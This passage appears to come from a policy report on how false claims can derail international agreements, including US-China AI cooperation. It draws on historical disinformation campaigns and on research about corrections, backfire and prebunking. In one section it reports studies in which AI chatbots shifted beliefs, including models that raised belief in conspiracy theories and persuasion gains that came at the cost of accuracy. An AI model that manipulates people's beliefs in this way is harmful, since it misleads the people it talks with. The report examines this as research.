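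The mistake is hard to discover afterwards because once one power races, the other has good reason to race too, which makes the false report seem correct. A government can also start racing because of a claim it knows to be false. If American officials learn that Beijing believes an untrue rumour about them, they should expect Beijing to stop holding back, and their own estimate of p should fall.

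Falsehoods can also change what a government thinks the results are worth. If somebody persuades it that racing alone is worth 3.5, perhaps by overstating how long a lead would last, restraint pays only when p is above 0.8, so an estimate of 0.75 no longer justifies restraint. If it believes that racing alone is worth 4 or more, restraint never pays, however trustworthy the other side is. Exaggerated warnings have the opposite effect. A government that wrongly subtracts 1 from both results of racing will restrain at any p above 1/3. If its estimate of p is 0.5, it will take a gamble that the true payoffs do not justify.

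People disagree about whether the real situation looks like the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it roughly does, because a race carries substantial risks even for the winner, which gives every leading nation a strong incentive to avoid one. People who expect the winner to gain lasting dominance at little risk would put a number above 4 in the bottom left cell, and correcting false claims about the other side would not change their minds.

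Some safety measures are worth taking whatever a rival does. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the dangers of its own systems because its own security requires it. A government that tests its models for the ability to design pathogens benefits even if its rival does no such tests. False claims about the rival do the most harm to forms of restraint, such as delaying a model, that a government will accept only if it expects the same in return.

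### Other ways to break an agreement

A campaign may be able to stop an agreement by winning over the few people who can block it, without changing what the whole government believes about its rival. The US Senate consents to a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting agree, so 34 of the 100 can always stop one. In a body that works by consensus, a single government can block an agreement. A campaign such as Build American AI's, which uses paid influencers, can put pressure on these people indirectly by changing what they think voters will punish.

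False claims can also target the body that checks whether each side is keeping its word. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is complying at 0.60, and believes that inspectors would give a compliant rival a clean report 90% of the time and a cheating one 30% of the time. A clean report then raises its estimate to about 0.82 (0.54 divided by 0.66), which is enough for restraint. But if the government believes a rumour that the inspectors give everyone a clean report, its estimate stays at 0.60, even though the rumour was not about the rival. This is why a false claim about an evaluator such as METR may deserve attention even when few people have seen it. However, evaluators make mistakes, and fair criticism of them helps governments judge how far to trust a report.

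People can also come to treat support for an agreement as a sign of which party someone is on. Legislators then suffer politically for supporting it, whatever they privately think of its merits. The posts that wrongly credited Democrats with the AI OVERWATCH Act could have had this effect on Republicans. If one American party has promised to withdraw from an agreement, foreign governments will doubt that the United States will keep to it after the next election, and they may hold back now.

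### Four questions about significance

The game and these other routes suggest four questions to ask about a false claim.

1. Does it reach decision-makers? These include leaders, negotiators, legislators with a decisive vote and the voters whom they fear. A claim that circulates only among people who have no influence on any of them can wait.
2. Does a decision turn on it? The test is whether the decision-makers would choose differently if they knew that the claim was false. Somebody who opposed an agreement before hearing the claim, and would still oppose it after a correction, is using the claim as a justification.
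3. Is there a deadline? Before a vote or a signing, a false claim has to hold up only until the day itself. Without a deadline, evidence has time to accumulate.
4. Can the damage be undone? People may correct a belief and still be unable to reverse what they did because of it. A government can rejoin a treaty that it left by mistake, but it cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded.

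A claim that fails either of the first two questions is not strategically significant, even if it is offensive. The other two help determine how urgent an answer is and how serious a mistake would be. Three earlier campaigns, all about international cooperation on issues other than AI, show how to apply these questions.

### The claim that the United States made the AIDS virus

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in Delhi, printed an anonymous letter that blamed AIDS on American military scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The story was hardly used again until October 1985, when the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated it. In 1986 Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, made it look scientific by arguing that the Americans had spliced two existing viruses together. By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in about 80 countries and 30 languages. It was false.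 HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus and was infecting people in central Africa decades before anyone could engineer a virus.

The official answer came from the Active Measures Working Group, a part-time interagency committee that the Reagan administration had set up in 1981. The Wilson Center describes the group's strategy as "Report-Analyze-Publicize". Diplomats reported local versions of a story, specialists in Washington analysed them, and the group published its findings. It described the AIDS campaign in detail in an August 1987 report. American officials also told Moscow that they would not work with Soviet scientists on AIDS while the campaign continued.

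That October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained about the report to the American secretary of state, George Shultz. A week later two senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences disowned the story in the government newspaper *Izvestia*, and Soviet media largely dropped it. In 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, Yevgeny Primakov, acknowledged the KGB's part in the campaign.

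Schoen and Lamb (2012), in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, give the group much of the credit, concluding that it imposed consequences on the Soviet Union that "reverberated all the way to the top". Gorbachev's complaint supports them, since he is unlikely to have raised a report that did not trouble him. But Gorbachev also wanted better relations with Washington, where he signed a treaty on nuclear missiles that December, and Soviet scientists wanted help with a growing epidemic. The report probably helped by giving American officials documented examples to confront Moscow with. It is much less clear that publicity would have been enough if Moscow had not wanted something from Washington.

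Little evidence suggests that the rebuttals changed the minds of people who had already heard the story. It spread fastest in 1986 and 1987, after American officials had begun to deny it. In a survey published in 2005, about a quarter of African Americans agreed that a government laboratory had produced the AIDS virus. The KGB's campaign does not fully explain that belief, because American health officials really had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study.

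By the four questions, this enormous campaign had modest strategic significance. It reached many governments, and Moscow hoped it would turn them against American military bases, but it is hard to name a base the United States lost because of it. The clearest harm to cooperation was a delay to joint research on AIDS, which happened because the campaign angered the American government, not because anyone there believed the story. The working group had no deadline, so it could spend years on its answer. An organisation facing a two-week campaign before a vote cannot do that, and an anonymous sponsor may have less to lose from exposure than the Soviet Union had.

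### The campaign against the UN migration compact

In July 2018 every United Nations member except the United States agreed on the text of the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration. They planned to adopt it at a conference in Marrakech on 10 December. The compact listed shared aims, such as better data on migration and action against smugglers. In the text, the members described it as "non-legally binding" and reaffirmed each state's right to set its own migration policy.

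In September, far-right activists, among them the Austrian Martin Sellner, began to spread petitions and videos against the compact. They and the parties that joined them said it would create a human right to migrate, bind governments to admit migrants and make criticism of migration a crime. The text contradicts all three claims. Critics also made the better argument that courts might one day use even a non-binding text to interpret the law, though lawyers disagree about how likely that is. Austria's government cited this risk as one of its reasons for withdrawing on 31 October.

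The answers came late. Chancellor Angela Merkel defended the compact in the German parliament on 21 November, and Louise Arbour, the UN's special representative for migration, repeated throughout the last weeks before Marrakech that it created no right to migrate. By the day of Merkel's speech, the United States, Hungary, Austria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Israel had announced that they would stay out. Slovakia followed, even though its foreign minister, Miroslav Lajčák, had presided over the General Assembly while diplomats negotiated the text. In Belgium the largest governing party quit the coalition over the compact, and the prime minister resigned on 18 December. A day later the General Assembly endorsed the compact by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions.

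False claims did not cause all of these withdrawals. The United States had left the talks in December 2017, before there was a full draft to misrepresent, and Hungary's government had been campaigning against immigration for years. Austria, by contrast, had accepted the text in July and rejected the same text in October, so something other than the wording must explain the reversal. The online campaign may have caused it, or the far-right Freedom Party, which was part of the governing coalition and disliked the compact on principle. Their effects are hard to separate because the party and the activists were addressing many of the same voters.

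The 152 votes are just as hard to credit to the rebuttals. Most of those governments had faced no strong campaign at home and had never threatened to leave. The rebuttals came before the vote, but there is little evidence that they stopped any government from leaving. The withdrawals after Merkel's speech also do not show that it backfired, because the campaign was already gaining ground.

The compact is a worrying case on each of the four questions. The claims reached ministers, at least some decisions probably depended on them, and the conference had a fixed date. Some of the damage was reversible, but only slowly. The United States endorsed the compact's aims in 2021, and Brazil, which had left in January 2019, rejoined in 2023, in both cases after voters had replaced the government. Answering the claims in September, before any party had committed itself, would have had a better chance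 of success, though nobody can know whether it would have worked.

### The pandemic agreement and national sovereignty

In 2022, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating an agreement on preparing for pandemics. Opponents soon claimed that it would end national sovereignty by letting the WHO order lockdowns and compulsory vaccination. The claim spread through social media and American cable television, and on 23 March 2023 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that countries should not cede authority to the WHO. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied the same day that no country would cede any sovereignty and called the claim "fake news".

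The negotiators also answered the claim about lockdowns in the agreement itself, by adding a clause under which nothing in the text gives the WHO authority to direct national laws or to impose travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. Readers can check the claim against that clause without trusting Tedros. The clause does not settle whether states should accept new duties on public health, which is a value judgement.

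The claim reached decision-makers. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators asked President Biden to withdraw his support for the agreement, calling a large expansion of the WHO's authority a threat to American sovereignty. President Trump ended American participation in the talks on his first day back in office in January 2025. In his order to leave the WHO, he mainly gave other reasons, such as its handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments. But that July his administration cited sovereignty when it rejected a related set of amendments to international health rules.

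Even so, the World Health Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that the committee vote the day before was 124 in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions. Slovakia, whose prime minister had objected on grounds of sovereignty, demanded the vote and then abstained. The result was better than the migration compact's, but it does not show that the WHO's early and frequent replies to the false claim worked. The American government, the most powerful opponent, had already left, and most of the other governments had spent three years writing the text and knew what was in it.

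The agreement is still not in force, mainly because countries have not settled an annex, rather than because of the sovereignty claim. The annex has to set out how countries will share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, states can sign the agreement only after they have adopted the annex. In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries want companies, when they get access to a pathogen, to sign contracts that oblige them to share benefits. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) records that governments confirmed in November that they were aiming for May 2027.

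An organisation that blamed misinformation for the delay would therefore be making a false claim itself. But the sovereignty claim could matter more later. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and in many countries ratification requires a vote in parliament. Members of those parliaments did not negotiate the text and may know it only from what its opponents say. In September one of the agreement's architects warned against further delay, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Delay also gives the sovereignty claim more time to reach those parliaments.

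### Claims about US-Chinese cooperation on AI

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety. The argument is that America should slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China slows down too, and China won't. This is the assurance game with p close to zero. Many of the people who make the argument told Thompson they were not experts on China.

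One common reason for setting p so low is the claim that China has no interest in AI safety. Tse lists evidence against this claim in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* (August 2025). China's regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, and they had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. The national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics. Tse has an interest in the matter because he runs Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, but these are public acts that others can check. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language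 on the subject yet in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

The claim that China has no interest is therefore false, but so is the claim that it shares the worries of American safety researchers and acts on them in the same way. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to developing superintelligence, deliberately chose encouraging statements. Sheehan points out that China's early AI rules were meant to protect its control of information, and that research on the safety of the most advanced systems is newer there than in the United States. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison in which Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,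 wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", the China Media Project (2025) replied that this belief "deserves caution". A government that restrained itself because it believed Clark could find that China had not done the same.

The absence of a loud public argument in China doesn't show what people there think, either. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) attributes the quiet to political control and warns American negotiators not to mistake it for consent.

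An organisation cannot rebut "China won't slow down", because it is a forecast, but it can say how much evidence there is for it. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (November 2026), Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese officials had pushed back against American calls for a slowdown. People in China's technology and policy circles were sceptical but did not reject the idea, much like their American counterparts. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown either.

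The related claim that China is already racing to build superintelligence has become harder to judge. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now. This is how a false report becomes true in the assurance game. By November 2026, however, jacquesthibs had reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". One company's ambition does not amount to a national race, but an organisation that had flatly denied any Chinese race would now have to qualify its denial.

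Beijing has its own estimate of p, and Chinese state media give it reasons to lower that estimate. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, while American politicians such as House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted experts who said that both camps were really trying to contain China. Their claim is partly true. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei did want to keep American restrictions on chip sales and slow China's progress. But he also wrote that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China", and wanting an advantage over a rival does not show that he is faking his fear of the technology. Chinese readers would quickly reject a correction that left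 out the chip restrictions.

Some people go further and say that the two governments cannot cooperate on AI at all. The record since 2024 contradicts them:

- In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met to discuss the risks of AI. That November Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.
- After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. They held its first session in September, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported.
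- Days later they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
- In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

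None of this amounts to mutual restraint in building more powerful systems. The details of the November agreement come mainly from the American side, and China's record of the meeting is short. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The claim that the two countries have agreed to slow down would therefore be as false as the claim that they cannot agree on anything.

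Among these claims, the one that China has no interest in AI safety comes closest to being strategically significant. Trump argues for its conclusion, that regulating AI would help China to overtake America. It is less certain that the claim affects any decision. Trump and the companies that oppose regulation have other reasons for their position, so a correction would probably not change their minds. The claim could matter more to legislators who would accept limits on AI if they thought that China might do the same. Mid-December 2026 is also worth watching, because Trump and Xi plan to meet again then at the G20 summit in Miami. If the claim discouraged Washington from sharing test methods or using the incident channel, later talks could repair most of the damage, but they could not undo the release of a dangerous model in the meantime.

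## What corrections do to belief

An organisation that corrects a false claim, such as the claim that China has no interest in AI safety, will mostly reach people who have already heard it. In experiments, corrections usually make them believe the claim less. Corrections rarely make anyone believe it more, though many communicators fear this. But people can go on reasoning from a claim after accepting that it is false, and the effects of some corrections fade within weeks. People who change a belief often keep the opinion that went with it or still vote the same way.

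### The warehouse fire

In 1988 the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that a closet had contained cans of paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire more often than a control group who had never read about them. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

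Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, repeated the experiment with 64 students to test whether a faster correction would help. Each student read 13 messages, one to a page, without turning back. One group read about the paint and gas in the fifth message and the correction in the sixth. Another group read the correction in the twelfth, and a control group learned from the start that the closet was empty. The students then answered ten questions, such as what could have caused the explosions.

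The control group gave an average of 1.3 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas. The students who received the late correction gave 3.5, and those who received the immediate correction gave 4.0. The difference between the two corrected groups was not significant, so correcting sooner had not measurably helped. More than 90% of the corrected students mentioned the correction when tested, so they had not forgotten it.

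Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, studied why people still rely on a false claim after it is corrected. In one version of their story about a fire, the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, where they could hardly have started it. Most readers remembered the paint and gas but seldom used them in their answers. People seem to hold on to a false claim because it explains something, and a bare denial leaves them without an explanation. In another experiment, with 81 students, some readers learned that the closet was empty and also that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

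| What the students read | Answers that fitted paint and gas | Answers that fitted arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare denial | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The denial alone had almost no effect. Adding another explanation moved students' answers most of the way to those of people who had never heard of the paint, although these students still mentioned the paint somewhere nearly as often as those who heard only the denial. This kind of correction would suit the story that an Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation. If people hear only that no such simulation took place, they will wonder where the story came from. Adding that a colonel described a thought experiment as though it had happened answers that question.

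The effect is probably smaller than the early work suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the best-known version of the experiment, Johnson and Seifert's from 1994, with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers that fitted the false report, and the control group gave 15.8. The gap was 0.69 standard deviations, against 1.52 in the original. Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) also repeated the experiment and found no gap. Their participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have made them think harder about the correction. However, their control group also read the words "oil paint and gas cylinders", which weakens the comparison.

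### The backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) tested corrections to politically charged claims. In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a news article in which President Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion. Among students who were not conservatives, 22% agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons without the correction, and 13% with it. Among conservatives, agreement was 32% without the correction and 64% with it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggested that people mentally argue against unwelcome facts and may end up with more arguments for their own side than they had before.

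That comparison included only 33 conservatives. If about half of them read the correction, the doubling came from about five people. The next spring, Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version of the Iraq experiment with new students, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the claim. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire. Among conservatives, 36% of those who had not read it agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who had. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on conservatives and moderates but had no significant effect on liberals. So two of these four corrections backfired, both in small groups of conservative students.

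In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum warned of a different backfire effect. He cited a 2005 paper by Skurnik and colleagues in which people, especially older ones, remembered a claim but forgot being told it was false. This is now called familiarity backfire, and the effect that Nyhan and Reifler reported is called worldview backfire. The evidence for Baum's advice against simply saying "X is false" has not held up well. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) found only one clear demonstration of familiarity backfire, in an unpublished manuscript. The experiment in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* included a list of vaccine myths that labelled them as myths without giving the facts, a format that should have been especially likely to backfire. It found no such effect, either immediately or a week later.

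There was evidence against worldview backfire even before Baum wrote. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) described an early paper by the political scientists Tom Wood and Ethan Porter, who had shown 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics. They found a backfire only on Iraq's weapons, and it disappeared when they used simpler wording. They later extended the work to five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 topics, and concluded that none of the corrections reliably backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave people evidence against their existing views in three large survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample,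 and found no backlash.

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer offered an explanation for the scattered backfires in a 2020 review of 31 studies. They found that 81% of the reported backfires came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Answers to a single question are often unreliable. Somebody who rates a claim 5 out of 10 today may rate it 7 next month for no reason. If a researcher corrects the claim in between, the increase looks like a backfire.

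*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this explanation, with 388 and 532 participants. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. About half then read a correction of around 60 words after each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. No claim backfired more often among people who had read the correction than among those who had not. Apparent backfires were most common for the claims that uncorrected participants rated least consistently (the correlations were −0.61 and −0.73). On average, people who had read corrections still believed the false claims less than the others did.

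In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) accepted that later research and news coverage had distorted his finding, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. In his view, false beliefs survive mainly because the effects of corrections fade while politicians and the media keep repeating the claims. Fear of strengthening a false claim among people who already believe it is therefore not a good reason for an organisation to stay silent, though it may have other good reasons.

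### How far beliefs move, and for how long

Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain for a 2021 article in *PNAS*. On average the fact-checks lowered belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Carey and colleagues found less lasting effects when they tested fact-checks of COVID-19 claims in the United States, Britain and Canada for a 2022 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The fact-checks worked at first, particularly on the people most inclined to believe the claims, but the improvement had gone by later surveys, even among people who had read several fact-checks. The results may differ because false stories about the virus were widespread at the time, so people kept hearing the claims.

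Competing messages can also undo a correction. In 2022 Nyhan, Porter and Wood published an experiment in which Americans read accurate news coverage of climate science. The coverage made their beliefs more accurate, but the gain soon faded, and an opinion article sceptical of the science also eroded it.

How much this matters depends on the deadline. Brookings published its commentary on SB 1047 three days before Governor Newsom had to decide, so a correction that lasted a week would have been enough. Parliaments will ratify the WHO's pandemic agreement over several years, so anyone who wants to keep the claim about lost sovereignty out of their debates will have to correct it many times.

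Correcting people's beliefs often doesn't change which candidate they support. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood studied Donald Trump's claims in the 2016 presidential campaign, including his suggestion in his convention speech that crime was rising sharply. People who read official crime figures, including Trump's supporters, became more accurate about crime but liked him no less. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) found that Trump's supporters also believed other claims of his less after a correction, but did not change how they planned to vote.

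Correcting a factual error can also leave policy opinions largely unchanged. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin found that Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, and that telling them the true number did little to change their views on immigration. A legislator could likewise accept that SB 1047 would not jail anyone for a failure of foresight and still vote against it because of its cost.

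Nearly all the participants in this research were students or members of the public. Legislators may respond differently, because they have staff to check claims but also voters and donors to please. In one of the few experiments on how legislators vote, Butler and Nickerson gave a random half of New Mexico's state representatives polling results from their own districts about a spending proposal. Those representatives became more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Information can therefore change a legislator's vote, but this information was about voters' wishes and did not correct a false claim about the proposal.

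### Who makes the correction

The evidence on whether sources matter is less clear than one might expect. Nyhan and Reifler attributed some of their articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the choice made no significant difference. In *Processing political misinformation*, it mattered little whether a correction came from a Republican or a Democrat. It mattered more whether people supported the politician who had made the claim.

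Corrections seem to be more persuasive when the speaker has an interest in saying the opposite. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested corrections of rumours about President Obama's health reform, and the most effective ones quoted a Republican, whose party opposed the reform. An organisation correcting the jail claim about SB 1047 could quote Andreessen Horowitz's concession on perjury, which would probably persuade a start-up founder more readily than Senator Wiener's letter.

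Distrust may make a correction backfire, increasing belief in the claim it denies. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) generally found no such effect. But when the researchers chose stories that made people suspicious of the correction, belief in the denied claim rose in participants' written answers, though not on rating scales. The paper gives the example of a city spokesperson whose denial looks self-serving to people who distrust local government. An AI company that denies a story about its own model is in a similar position. The finding is too mixed to show that the denial would do harm, but the company would do better to let somebody else check the story.

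### What happens when nobody answers

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch studied silence directly in six experiments with 1,773 people, which they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. Participants followed a public discussion, in most of the experiments about vaccination, in which a science denier made a case against the scientific evidence. In some versions nobody answered. In others an advocate for science replied in one of two ways, or in both:

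- In a topic rebuttal, the advocate gave the facts, such as the evidence that a vaccine is safe.
- In a technique rebuttal, the advocate pointed out the trick in the argument. For example, a denier who demands that a vaccine be 100% safe is asking for something that no medical product can offer.

Schmid and Betsch found that the denier did the most damage to people's attitudes and intentions when nobody answered. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the damage, and using both together was no better than using one. They found no sign of backfire, even among American conservatives, whom they had considered a vulnerable group.

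Schmid and Betsch's experiments provide the best experimental argument for answering, but they apply to an audience that has already heard the denier. The rebuttals reduced the harm without removing all of it, so the audience would have been better off if the discussion had never happened. Schmid and Betsch therefore thought it better for an advocate to stay away if that would make the organisers cancel. An organisation that has found a false claim on an obscure account is closer to that situation than to a debate whose audience has already heard the denier. Participants also answered straight after the discussion, so the experiments do not show how long the benefit lasts.

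Technique rebuttal appeals to an organisation that covers many disputes because the same tricks recur. Opponents of SB 1047 who said developers would have to "guarantee" safety were attributing an impossible expectation to the bill, and an organisation could explain this without discussing whether the bill was wise.

### Prebunking

Prebunking can warn people about one particular false claim or about a manipulative technique that many false claims share. Roozenbeek and colleagues published the largest test of the second approach in *Science Advances* in 2022. They made five short videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers then ran two of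 the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked viewers a single question within about a day. Viewers recognised the technique about five percentage points more often than people who had not seen the video. The gain is modest, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply.

People who can recognise a manipulation technique will not necessarily reject a falsehood. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier studies of games that teach players how manipulators work. They concluded that the games had mainly made people more likely to call any news false, including true news. Prebunking that has this effect could harm cooperation on AI, which depends on governments believing accurate reports about each other. People also forget the lesson over time. Maertens and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that warnings in text or video could still work after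 a month, that the effects of games faded faster, and that reminders helped.

Experiments on climate misinformation have had conflicting results on whether prebunking, or countering false claims in advance, works against a strong campaign. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017) describes experiments in which a warning about misleading arguments, including the tobacco industry's use of fake experts, cancelled the effect of a misleading text about scientific agreement on climate change. But in 2024, Spampatti and colleagues tested six kinds of advance message against real climate disinformation with 6,816 people in 12 countries, and found that all six gave almost no protection. Their participants read a series of false statements, which is closer to what people meet in an organised campaign. Prebunking also requires predicting the false claim. That would have been feasible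 for the UN migration compact, because opponents often say that such agreements will override national law.

### Conversations with an AI model

The largest lasting effects come from conversations with an AI model, a method that did not exist when Baum wrote. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model tried to talk the treatment group out of their theories by answering the evidence they had given, and it discussed something else with the control group. In the treatment group, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

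Later studies helped explain why the model persuaded people. When the same researchers told it to persuade people without using facts or evidence, the effect disappeared. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the effect was just as strong among people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so participants were probably not simply deferring to a machine.

In early 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory could raise belief in it about as effectively as a model told to argue against it could lower belief. In a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the changes that made AI models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make them less accurate. An organisation that used a chatbot to correct claims about AI would therefore need to check what the chatbot told people. The company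 that made the chatbot might also have a stake in the claim, a problem that the conspiracy studies did not have.

Getting people to take part is also difficult. Costello's participants were paid, and someone who shares a rumour about an AI bill has little reason to discuss it with a machine. But a legislator's aide who wants to understand a disputed clause might well do so.

### Warnings to the speakers

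Another approach is to influence the people who make false claims. Nyhan and Reifler tested this by sending warning letters to state legislators before the November 2012 elections. Their experiment covered 1,169 legislators in nine states where the fact-checker PolitiFact was active. About 1% of those sent letters then received a negative rating or had their accuracy questioned in public, compared with nearly 3% of the others.

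That is a large relative difference, but it comes from very few people. If a third of the legislators received the letters, 1% of that group is about four. The measure also counts only falsehoods that somebody noticed, and legislators might have avoided trouble by saying less. In a later field experiment by Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, Italian politicians whose claims had been fact-checked made fewer incorrect statements for several weeks, which makes the American result more believable.

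A warning only works on somebody with a reputation to lose, such as a state senator or a venture capital firm, so it won't work on someone who runs 400 fake accounts.

### How far the results apply to AI risk

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on correcting a false claim about AI risk. The closest work is Hoes and Gilardi's study of headlines about catastrophe, which did not include a false claim or a correction. Any estimate of how corrections would work here therefore has to come from research on other subjects, mostly vaccines, climate and party politics.

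The results should apply best to claims that readers can check against a document. Wood and Porter mostly corrected politicians' statements with official figures, much as a list of sponsors corrects the claim about the AI OVERWATCH Act. These corrections do not depend on expert opinion about AI. They may work better than corrections on climate, because many people have not yet tied their view of AI to their party. The campaigns of 2026 were pushing them to make that connection, however.

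It is much less clear that the results apply to claims about how dangerous AI is. People who correct a falsehood about vaccines or climate can point to near-unanimous agreement among experts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and more than a third gave at least 10%. It would therefore be false to say that experts agree AI is likely to kill everyone, or that they agree it is safe. Baum saw this difficulty in 2018 and suggested starting with narrower points on which agreement should be easier, such as the existence of projects to build artificial general intelligence.

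Some of the other methods also become harder to use. Warning people about fake experts helps when the dissenters have no real standing in the subject. But some of the most distinguished AI researchers think the danger is extreme and others think it is negligible, so the same warning would teach people to dismiss a genuine expert. A chatbot can use a great deal of evidence against a conspiracy theory, but it would have to rely mostly on arguments when discussing whether AI will escape human control. An organisation that deployed it for that purpose would be campaigning for an opinion.

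An organisation could test the easier cases itself at modest cost. It could show several thousand people the claim that SB 1047 would have jailed developers for failing to foresee harm, and give a randomly chosen half the correction. Three weeks later, it could ask everyone several questions about what the bill said and whether they would have supported it.

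## How a rebuttal can spread the claim it answers

Corrections usually lower belief in a false claim among people who have already heard it. But some readers of a public rebuttal will not have heard the claim before, and other people will hear it from journalists or politicians who found it in the rebuttal. Whether publishing does more good than harm therefore depends heavily on how many people already knew the claim.

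### Four routes of amplification

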